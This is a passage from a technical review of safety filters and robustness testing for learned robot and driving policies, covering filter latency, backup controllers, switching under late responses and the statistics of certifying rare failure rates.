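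The search added about 0.9 ms per candidate, roughly the time needed to run the critic and the safe actor once each. This suggests that the program handled the candidates one at a time. Graphics processors can usually run small networks on hundreds of inputs at once, so processing the candidates together might remove much of this delay. Tabbara and colleagues suggest using fewer candidates or training a network to output the closest safe action directly.

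The table shows the results for the camera-based filter, with 50 test scenes per task.

| Result | No filter | Closest safe action | Direct switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 44% |
| Moving a block: success | 100% | 40% | 46% |
| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 5% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 80% | 86% |
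| Stacking three blocks: success | 0% | 52% | 33% |

The two versions of the filter differed in collisions by one scene for moving a block and three for wiping, which could easily be chance. Both allowed many collisions, and with either one the wiping robot removed very little dirt, often because it jittered in front of an obstacle.

These tests don't show the effect of the filter's delay, because the simulator paused until the filter responded. In the block-moving task, the arm could move up to 5 cm in any one direction per control step, or 22 cm during a 220 ms search. The filter counted anything closer than 2 cm to an obstacle as a collision, so on a real robot the search would probably be too slow to prevent many collisions. Even direct switching left only 7 ms of the time budget. That was enough for the controller in these tests, a simple script that ran in under 0.5 ms, but a large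 policy such as π0.5 would need much more time.

### Slowing down along the planned path

Filters can be much faster when they start from measured positions. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a path-consistent filter, which changes the robot's speed along its path but not the path itself, and works with policies that output action chunks.

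The filter turns each chunk into a smooth path and speed profile. About once a millisecond, it checks a short continuation of this motion followed by braking along the same path. It calculates the space the robot might occupy before it stops and the space a nearby person might reach, allowing for limits on the person's speed and acceleration, sensor delay and measurement errors. If the spaces don't overlap, the robot continues. Otherwise, the robot carries out the last stop that passed the check. It therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided the assumed limits are correct.

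Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka FR3 arm that put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. Each safety check took 0.20 ms on average, compared with 0.64 ms for a CBF filter. Computing a new path took about 5 ms more, but the robot did this only once per chunk, about five times a second. Both filters' checks took less than a millisecond, so the difference probably had little effect on safety.

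For tasks that allow contact, the filter can limit the robot's kinetic energy instead of requiring a complete stop. In tests of sorting, taking blocks from a person's hand, and putting a fork through the mouth hole of a printed face, the filtered robot never violated its safety limits, while the unfiltered robot violated them 56% of the time.

This method suits obstacles that will soon move away. If someone leaves a box in the robot's path, slowing down can prevent a collision but can't get the robot past it. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work. A walking robot would also need a backup other than stopping.

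### Choosing when to check again

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both an action and how long to hold it before the next decision. Longer holds save computing and network traffic, but the controller can't detect or respond to a push until the next decision. In their simulated pendulum, decisions can be up to 400 ms apart, which is long enough for a small uncorrected lean to more than double.

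A safety filter, which they call run-time assurance, checks each choice. It predicts the pendulum's angle q at the end of the hold time τ:

q̂ = q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈.

Here q̇ is the angular speed, and q̈ is the acceleration that a linear model predicts for the current state and proposed action. If the predicted angle is more than 8.6° from upright, the filter rejects both the action and the hold time. It then applies a backup command, −Kx, where x is the angle and angular speed and K is a fixed set of gains. The controller decides again after 50 ms, the shortest hold time.

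Suppose the pendulum is leaning by 2.9° and falling at 11.5° per second, and the policy proposes zero torque. The formula predicts a lean of 10.9° after a 400 ms hold, so the filter intervenes. For a 300 ms hold, it predicts 8.2°, so the filter accepts the action. But the formula assumes constant acceleration, and a falling pendulum's acceleration increases, so the lean would actually reach 9.3° after 300 ms. The backup would then command 3.6 Nm of torque from a motor that can deliver only 2 Nm. Full torque could still save the pendulum, but the stability proof would no longer apply.

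The proof concerns V(x) = xᵀPx, a measure of how far the pendulum is from standing still and upright, where P is a fixed matrix. If the backup holds its command for a time τ, the linear model moves from x to M(τ)x. Haroon and colleagues prove that V never increases from one decision to the next, whatever the starting state, if and only if

P − M(τ)ᵀ P M(τ)

has no negative eigenvalues. They confirmed this at the shortest hold time for the pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadcopter moving in two dimensions.

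The result assumes an accurate linear model, no disturbances and a command within the motor's limits. It also doesn't bound the angle, which can grow temporarily while V falls. The proof therefore doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the filter prevents violations of the angle limit "by construction".

For a three-dimensional quadcopter, the condition fails at the shortest hold time of 40 ms. The backup would be stable in the linear model only if it acted at least once every 37 ms or so. The trained policy never triggered the filter in the reported tests, so they don't show whether the backup would have worked.

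Haroon and colleagues then added disturbances. The table gives the average time between decisions for the learned policy and for a classical method. The classical method chooses the longest hold for which the linear model predicts that V will fall fast enough. The last column shows how often the filter overrode the learned policy.

| Simulated machine and disturbance | Learned policy | Classical method | Overrides |
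|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, none | 389 ms | 202 ms | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, constant 0.2 Nm | 249 ms | 200 ms | 26% |
| Pendulum, constant 0.5 Nm | 79 ms | 199 ms | 89% |
| Pendulum, 1 Nm impulses | 242 ms | 199 ms | 42% |
| Pole on cart, none | 319 ms | 212 ms | 0.02% |
| Pole on cart, constant 2 N | 199 ms | 121 ms | 10% |
| Pole on cart, 4 N impulses | 311 ms | 204 ms | 0% |

Every episode with the learned policy ended safely, but under the stronger constant torque this was mostly due to the backup. Under that torque, the learned policy also made decisions more often than the classical method, although the paper reports that the learned policy kept longer intervals between decisions under all conditions.

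The filter's prediction leaves out the disturbance, but frequent checks limit the resulting error. On its own, a constant torque of 0.5 Nm would turn the pendulum by about 7° during a 400 ms hold but only 0.1° during a 50 ms hold.

The impulse results are harder to interpret because each decision carried a 5% chance of an impulse, so a policy that made fewer decisions probably received fewer impulses per second. The two-dimensional quadcopter hardly reacted to any disturbance, but the disturbances changed only its thrust, while the filter mainly monitored its tilt. A gust that tips the quadcopter over would be a harder test.

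### Switching when the policy is late

A safety layer can also step in because the policy hasn't responded in time. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studies this for a self-driving car whose learned policy usually responds quickly but occasionally takes much longer. A policy trained to allow for the longest delays would drive slowly all the time. Their design uses the learned policy but switches to a simpler controller, such as a rule-based one, when the policy is late.

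The designer has to choose how long to wait for the policy before switching to the backup. Suppose the cart's policy makes ten decisions a second and takes 50 ms for 99% of them but 300 ms for the rest. If the backup takes over after 60 ms, it does so about once every ten seconds. If it waits 310 ms, it never takes over, but at 2 m/s the cart travels 62 cm during the wait instead of 12 cm. The wait counts as detection time, so the safety margin has to cover it.

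Su and colleagues describe the switch as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. In the basic version, the clock starts at zero and the switch waits for an observation. If one arrives before the time limit, the learned policy chooses the action. If not, the simpler controller takes over until a chosen condition holds, such as a clear road.

They then convert the automaton into a Markov decision process whose choices are the time limit and the backup controller. Model checking calculates how well different switching rules perform. They search for a rule that meets every hard requirement, such as avoiding collisions, and best balances softer goals, such as comfort and efficiency. The rule can change the time limit during a drive or choose it at random from a fixed set.

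These guarantees apply only to the model. If long delays are more common on the road than in the model, or tend to cluster, the chosen rule may not meet its safety requirements.

Late sensor data is also a problem for the basic design. Switching to the simpler controller doesn't produce an earlier response, because that controller waits for an observation before it acts. A machine that has to stay safe when its sensors stop sending data needs a backup that can act without new data, for example by carrying out a stop that the filter has already checked.

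### When a correction makes the policy fail

A safety filter's correction can prevent a collision but still cause the task to fail. Policies that learn by imitating demonstrations are especially vulnerable, because the filter may put the system in a position that the demonstrations didn't include.

In the block-sorting task, Römer and colleagues' robot succeeded in 80% of runs with the path-consistent filter and 43% with the CBF filter. With 30 runs each, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Without a filter, the robot succeeded in 77% of runs, but never safely. They plotted the gripper's paths over the training data and found that the CBF filter had often pushed the arm into areas that the demonstrations didn't cover, where the policy struggled to recover.

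The gap was larger in simulation. Across three tasks with a moving obstacle, the path-consistent filter had an average success rate of 69% or 72%, depending on the safety rule, and the CBF filter had 4%. With the filter's safety stops turned off, the rate was 70%. This is strong evidence against pairing these policies with that CBF filter, but a CBF designed to keep the arm near familiar positions might do much better.

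The problem also affects scripted controllers. Tabbara and colleagues tested a simulated robot on stacking three blocks, with a filter that chose the closest safe action. The robot picked the blocks in the right order in 80% of tests but completed the stack in only 52%. Most failures happened because the filter left the gripper in a position from which the controller couldn't grasp the block. In a few tests, the filter moved the arm out of the main camera's view, which made the filter's safety estimates less reliable.

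Slowing the robot along its planned path avoids many unfamiliar positions, but the speed can still be unfamiliar. Römer and colleagues therefore left velocity out of the policy's inputs. This approach may be difficult to combine with the delay-aware policies described earlier, which need their recent actions to estimate the machine's current position. If a filter has slowed the robot, those actions no longer match its motion, so the policy should receive the commands the motors actually carried out.

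More varied demonstrations could also help. Tabbara and colleagues point out that policies can learn safe behaviour from demonstrations of good responses to risky situations. People could prepare a policy for a filter by demonstrating how to finish the task from the positions the filter tends to produce. Neither paper tests whether this reduces failures after corrections.

A third option is to train the policy with the filter active. Haroon and colleagues penalised the policy for each override and gave it a signal showing whether the filter had intervened at the previous step. In undisturbed tests, the best policies needed the backup for less than 2% of decisions on average. Removing the filter and its penalty cut the pendulum policy's average hold time from 385 to 266 ms and also shortened hold times for the pole on the cart and the two-dimensional quadcopter. The three-dimensional quadcopter's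 hold time stayed at about 300 ms, but its tilt roughly doubled.

However, a policy can learn to depend on the filter, as happened in the *CBF-RL* experiments when training included no safety reward. The filter's delay during training also needs to match its delay on the real machine. If the simulator pauses while the filter computes, the policy learns to recover from corrections that arrive immediately, but in real operation they arrive later, when the machine is closer to the obstacle and possibly moving faster.

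## How robustness to noise and delay is tested

Engineers test a policy's robustness by running it many times under disturbances and counting the failures. The result applies only to the disturbances they chose, and two of the main benchmark suites include many kinds of noise but no delay. Showing that failures are rare takes many episodes. If a policy completes 45 episodes without a failure, engineers can be 90% confident that it fails in less than 5% of episodes. To be equally confident that it fails in fewer than one in a million, they need about 2.3 million episodes without a failure.

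*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested four simulated driving policies for 10,000 episodes per setting. Sensor noise of 5% made the best policy fail most of the time, while delay hardly changed its failure rate. The study did not test noise and delay together.

### What to disturb

A test can change what the policy observes, the actions that reach the motors, the machine itself, or the timing. The tester also has to choose how strong each disturbance is and how it varies over time.

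*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared several patterns of disturbance on a simulated cart that balances a pole. All four learned controllers performed fairly well under white noise, which changes independently at every step and averages to zero. They failed at much lower strengths when a constant push began two steps into the run, but they withstood a much stronger push if it lasted only two steps. An error in the sensor readings that lasted two steps had no effect, even when it was very large.

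Testing with white noise alone would have missed the controllers' weakness against a steady force, such as the pull of a slope. Two of the four controllers had trained against an adversary that pushed the cart, but they withstood random pushes no better than the other two.

Glossop averaged the score over the steps in each run, and a run ended early if the controller failed. So under some strong pushes, a controller that quickly dropped the pole scored higher than one that kept it upright. A safety test should therefore count failures directly.

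*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes disturbances applied during both training and testing from those applied only during testing. On a simulated running robot, PPO's reward fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when PPO had trained without noise. The paper also used a large language model as an adversary. The model received the robot's current state and reward and returned a false state, which the policy then acted on. These false states harmed PPO more than random errors drawn from the same range.

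### Imitating delay

Many simulators pause while the policy computes, so the simulated world doesn't change during that time. The test program therefore has to add the delay, usually with a queue. The cart from the earlier sections acts every 100 ms, so a 200 ms delay is two steps. The program can either give the policy the reading from two steps ago or give it the current reading and hold each action back for two steps.

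Both methods give the policy the same information except at the start of an episode, when the queue is empty. The program has to fill it with placeholders, such as copies of the first reading or commands to stand still. The choice of placeholders can affect the results in short episodes.

If the machine has a safety filter, a realistic test has to delay the filter's readings and corrections as well as the policy's actions. If the program delays only the policy's actions, and the filter checks each one against the simulator's current state just before it reaches the motors, the filter has no delay. The test then makes the filter look safer than it would be on a real machine.

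Repeating each action for several steps isn't a substitute for delay, because each decision still uses a current reading and takes effect immediately.

The program can imitate jitter by drawing a new delay for every message, but it then needs a rule for messages that arrive out of order. Independent draws are also unrealistic if slow messages come in clusters, as Wikman and colleagues found on real Wi-Fi. Replaying recorded delays preserves the clusters and lets researchers test every policy with the same delays.

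A tester can also keep the simulator running while the policy computes, as Xu and colleagues did in their tests on city streets. The test then includes the real computing time, but the results depend on the computer and can change from run to run. As a compromise, a tester could record computing times on the robot's own computer and replay them in a simulator that pauses while the policy computes.

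### What the benchmark suites can inject

*safe-control-gym* (2021) provides a pole on a cart and two simplified quadcopters. It can disturb the control inputs, the state measurements and the machine's inertial properties, and repeat the same disturbances for every controller. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these options may make it more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving policies from simulation to real robots.

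Robust Gymnasium has more than 60 tasks and four kinds of disturbance: random noise, adversarial attacks, changes to the robot's body, and changes to its surroundings. Gu and colleagues mention time delays as one reason observations can be wrong. However, they define the disturbed observation as a function of the current state, so it cannot represent a delayed observation, which depends on an earlier state.

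The suite in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) can delay observations, actions and rewards while also adding noise, changing physical parameters and making sensors stick or drop out.

| Suite | Sensor noise | Action noise | Changes to the machine | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-control-gym | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Robust Gymnasium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate mode |
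| Real-world RL suite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observations, actions, rewards |

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. GS and colleagues used its tasks and added their own noise and delay between the policy and the simulator. If the benchmark doesn't define the delay, each research group will probably implement it differently, which makes results hard to compare, even though a programmer could add a queue to most simulators in a few lines of code.

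### How many episodes are enough

Suppose a policy fails in k of N independent episodes. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the failure rate p at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only δ:

P(k or fewer failures in N episodes, if the failure rate is p) = δ.

At any higher failure rate, such a good result would be even less likely. The bound will therefore be below the true failure rate at most a fraction δ of the time, where δ is 0.1 for 90% confidence.

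If there were no failures, the probability on the left is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives

N = ln(0.1)/ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 5%, N is 44.9, so the tester needs 45 episodes. For a rate of one in a million, N is about 2.3 million. If each episode lasted ten seconds, running them all would take almost nine months without a break.

The simpler margin of error in many textbooks doesn't work here because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed failure rate. After a single successful episode, it would give a failure rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero.

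A policy can also pass with some failures, but this takes more episodes. The table shows the smallest number of episodes needed for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, as calculated by GS and colleagues.

| Failures | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

One suggested way to save time is to add episodes only while a pass still seems possible. This makes the bound on the failure rate invalid unless the tester corrects for the repeated checks. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 5% of episodes, and the tester passes it after 45 episodes with no failures, after 77 with at most one, or after 105 with at most two. The policy then has an 18% chance of passing, rather than the 10% the bound allows.

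Unlike the exit-probability bounds described earlier, this method doesn't require a mathematical model of the machine. But the episodes have to resemble real use, because ten thousand runs on a dry floor don't put a bound on the failure rate on a wet one.

### Testing many settings at once

The more settings a tester tries, the more likely an unsafe policy is to pass one of them by luck. If a policy's failure rate is right at the limit in nine settings, and each test has a 10% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 61%.

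The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error, δ, by the number of settings. For nine settings, δ falls from 0.1 to 0.011, which keeps the chance of any wrong pass to at most 10%. With no failures and a 5% limit, each setting then needs 88 episodes instead of 45.

GS and colleagues use this correction to map an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a policy is reliable enough to use. The guarantee covers only the settings they tested. A policy that passes with delays of two and five steps will probably also pass with three, but the statistics don't prove it. They applied the correction separately to each policy and type of disturbance, so the chance of at least one wrong pass in the whole study is higher than 10%.

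### Searching for rare failures

When failures are rare, a tester can look for them deliberately instead of waiting for them to happen. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for this. Suppose the cart crashes only if ten successive bumps add more than 1.5 m/s to its speed. If the bumps are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, this happens in about one episode in a million. The tester can instead draw the bumps from a distribution centred on +0.15 m/s, so that about half of all episodes end in a crash. Each crash then counts not as one crash but as

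p(w)/q(w),

where p(w) is the probability density of that sequence of bumps under the real noise and q(w) is its density under the altered noise. In this example, no crash counts for more than 0.000013. Averaging over 1,000 episodes gives the true failure rate with a typical error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 180 million episodes to be as accurate.

This method needs an accurate noise model. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted episodes, so certifying a failure rate requires another bound, usually one that depends on a limit on the weights. The altered noise can also cause the test to miss other kinds of failure. For example, bumps that slow the cart might cause a vehicle behind to hit it, but this test would almost never produce such a crash. The estimated failure rate would then be too low, and the tester couldn't tell from the results.

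Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find failures. A second program chooses the disturbances and earns more reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances than with unlikely ones. For the cart, the most likely sequence that adds 1.5 m/s is ten equal bumps of 0.15 m/s. A single bump of 1.5 m/s would add the same speed but is 15 standard deviations from the average.

This gives engineers a realistic failure to study but not a failure rate, because many other sequences also cause crashes. The search may also miss the most likely one.

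In falsification, the tester sets limits on the disturbances but doesn't need to know their probabilities. An optimiser then searches within those limits for a sequence of disturbances that makes the safety function h negative at some point in the episode. One such sequence disproves any claim that the machine is always safe within those limits. If the search finds none, the claim is still unproven unless the search covered every possibility, which is rarely feasible.

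Both searches could be useful for testing delay, because the timing of a stall matters. Suppose the cart's computer stalls once per 100-step episode, and the stall causes a crash only if it begins in one of three steps near the wall. With random timing, 3% of episodes end in a crash. A search can look for those three steps directly.

### Noise in the CORE-RL tests

GS and colleagues designed their method for buyers who can't see inside a policy, such as telecom operators that use control software from several vendors. The buyer sends observations to the policy, receives actions, and counts failed episodes. An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or if the total safety cost exceeds 100.

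Four policies were trained on each of three tasks. One used PPO, and another used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that also limits the size of each update. The other two used Lagrangian versions of these algorithms, which add a safety constraint. SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal involve driving to goals past hazards, while SafetyAnt involves controlling a four-legged robot with a speed limit. A policy passed a setting if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

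Without disturbances, only two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The table shows how often the three TRPO-Lagrangian policies failed under Gaussian noise.

| Noise | SafetyCar | SafetyPointGoal | SafetyAnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 5%, sensors | 74.1% | 38.9% | 92.0% |
| 10%, sensors | 83.4% | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| 5%, actuators | 4.4% | 3.1% | 13.1% |
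| 10%, actuators | 4.4% | 3.0% | 36.0% |

Sensor noise caused severe problems in all three tasks, while actuator noise mattered only for the four-legged robot. The noise levels are relative to the range of each sensor or actuator. If 5% means a standard deviation of 5% of that range, a distance sensor that reads up to 3 m would have a typical error of 15 cm, with a new error at every step. A policy trained with noisy sensors might have done much better.

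A test should count both safety violations and task failures, because noise can reduce violations while making the policy fail its task more often. In SafetyAnt, the PPO policy exceeded its safety budget in 98% of episodes without noise and in none with 5% sensor noise, but its task failure rate rose from 16% to 86%. The robot probably couldn't run fast enough to break the speed limit with the noise added.

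Random sensor noise drawn uniformly at the 5% level raised TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate on SafetyCar to 56%, but the failure rate was only 4.7% under an adversarial attack on the sensors at the 6% level. An adversary should be able to do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so either the two tests measured size differently or the attack was weak.

Changing the car's mass and friction by up to 25% had little effect on this policy's failure rate, which stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%. Rearranging the course had a larger effect, raising the failure rate to 19% with the "mild" changes and 16% with the "hard" ones, so these labels don't match how difficult the changes were for this policy.

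### Fewer failures with more delay

GS and colleagues tested delay only on SafetyCar, by holding back the policy's actions for one, two or five steps. The table gives the combined failure rates without noise.

| Policy | No delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| TRPO | 19.7% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.7% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
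| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Unconstrained PPO completed the task in every one of these episodes, so all its failures were safety failures. Their rate fell from 19.5% to 12.4% as the delay grew, which is far too large a drop to be chance with 10,000 episodes per setting. Unconstrained TRPO followed the same pattern. PPO-Lagrangian failed more often with delay because it completed the task less often. Its safety failures stayed between 3.4% and 3.7%.

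One possible explanation is that delay slowed the car, though this is only conjecture. An unconstrained policy does little to avoid hazards, so it may run into fewer of them if it covers less ground in each episode. Delay may also have changed the car's route. To find out, a tester would need to record the car's speed, its path and its safety cost per goal reached.

The results for TRPO-Lagrangian are consistent with the first explanation. With a five-step delay and no noise, its average reward fell from 23.4 to 18.6 while its average safety cost barely changed, so its safety cost per unit of reward rose by 24%. If reward is a fair measure of progress, the delay made this policy less safe per unit of progress, even though it failed slightly less often per episode.

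The paper's detailed results don't support its main text's description of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy as unreliable under delay. The policy passed in seven of the nine settings with delay and in none of the three without it. When the runs at all three levels of actuator noise are combined, its failure rate was 4.7% without delay and 4.2% with it. This difference is probably real but too small to matter much in practice.

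These tests don't show that delay is harmless. The paper gives the delays in steps rather than milliseconds, so the results are hard to apply to a real machine. The delay tests also included actuator noise but no sensor noise. Since actuator noise had almost no effect on this car, the tests can't show whether noise and delay are worse together. Liu and Thapa Magar found that delay and a rotated camera were.

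### One seed and a narrow pass mark

GS and colleagues trained each policy from only one random seed. This is enough for a buyer testing one particular policy, but not for comparing algorithms. The 10,000 episodes measure how one trained network behaves, and another network trained with the same algorithm might have a very different failure rate. The study therefore doesn't establish that TRPO-Lagrangian is generally safer than PPO-Lagrangian.

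Many verdicts on SafetyCar also depend on tiny differences. In a group of nine settings, 449 failures out of 10,000 give an upper bound of 4.99%, which passes, while 451 give 5.01%, which fails. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the test with perfect actuators, at 5.10%, but passed with 10% Gaussian actuator noise, at 4.84%.

Differences this small can easily be due to chance. Repeating the undisturbed test for other parts of the study gave failure rates of 4.59% and 4.81%, compared with 4.60% the first time. Whether a policy passes can also depend on how many other settings the tester includes, because the Bonferroni correction raises the bound as settings are added. Without that correction, the original 460 failures would give a bound of about 4.9%, which is a pass.

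The safety budget matters much more. For TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyCar, the average upper bound over the nine adversarial settings was 5.2% with the chosen budget of 100. It rose to 22% with a budget of 50 and 46% with a budget of 25. The policy was trained with a limit of 25 on its average cost, so many individual episodes could exceed that limit.

The reward bounds are too loose to be useful. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

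true average ≥ observed average − (b − a)√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible total rewards. The published figures imply a range of 20,000, although the average reward on SafetyCar was only about 23. The inequality therefore guarantees an average of at least −277, which doesn't even rule out a policy that makes no progress. Reducing the gap from 300 points to 1 would take 900 million episodes per setting. A narrower range would help much more, but only if no episode could fall outside it.

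The cost bounds use a range of 1,000 and are more informative. For the same policy without noise, the observed average cost was 28.9 and the upper bound was 43.9.

### What simulators miss

Tests on real machines include every source of delay, but they rarely have enough runs to support a strong claim. The four-legged robot that Mestres and colleagues tested on a slippery ramp stayed safe in four out of five runs. This shows, with 90% confidence, only that its failure rate is below 58%. Römer and colleagues' filtered robot arm had no safety violations in 30 block-sorting runs, which puts its failure rate below 7.4% at the same confidence level.

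Simulators can run far more episodes than physical tests, but a queue can reproduce a delay only if the tester knows how the delay behaves. A fixed-length queue can't reproduce delays that vary with the situation. For example, Tabbara and colleagues' filter took about five times as long when it had to search for a safe action as when it switched directly to a backup. A test that used the average delay would miss that the slow responses happen when the robot is in danger.

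Delay can also depend on what else the computer is doing. If the policy and the filter share a processor, each may slow the other, and overheating may slow both. Shin and colleagues found that lateness reduced a controller's accuracy on one computer but had no measurable effect on another. A test result therefore applies to a policy running on a particular computer, with its usual software and workload.

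Other delays, such as camera exposure and motor response times, occur outside the computer. A simulator may leave them out by producing each image instantly and applying a motor's full force at the next step.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can include more of these delays by connecting the robot's real computer and network to a simulator that runs in real time. It avoids the danger of real crashes but can't run faster than the robot would, so thirty such setups would need about nine days to complete 2.3 million ten-second episodes. The tests would still miss the camera and motor delays unless the tester included those parts or modelled them.

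Engineers can also measure the total delay on the real machine by commanding a sudden movement and timing how long the sensors take to detect it. Thousands of these measurements, taken under a normal workload, would let them simulate realistic delays, including some rare stalls, by replaying the recorded values.

GS and colleagues say that their method still needs testing in a real deployment. Even a few hardware runs can disprove a simulated result, though they are too few to confirm it. If a policy failed in at most 5% of episodes, the chance of three or more failures in the first ten runs would be at most about 1%, so an engineer who saw three should stop relying on the simulator's estimate.
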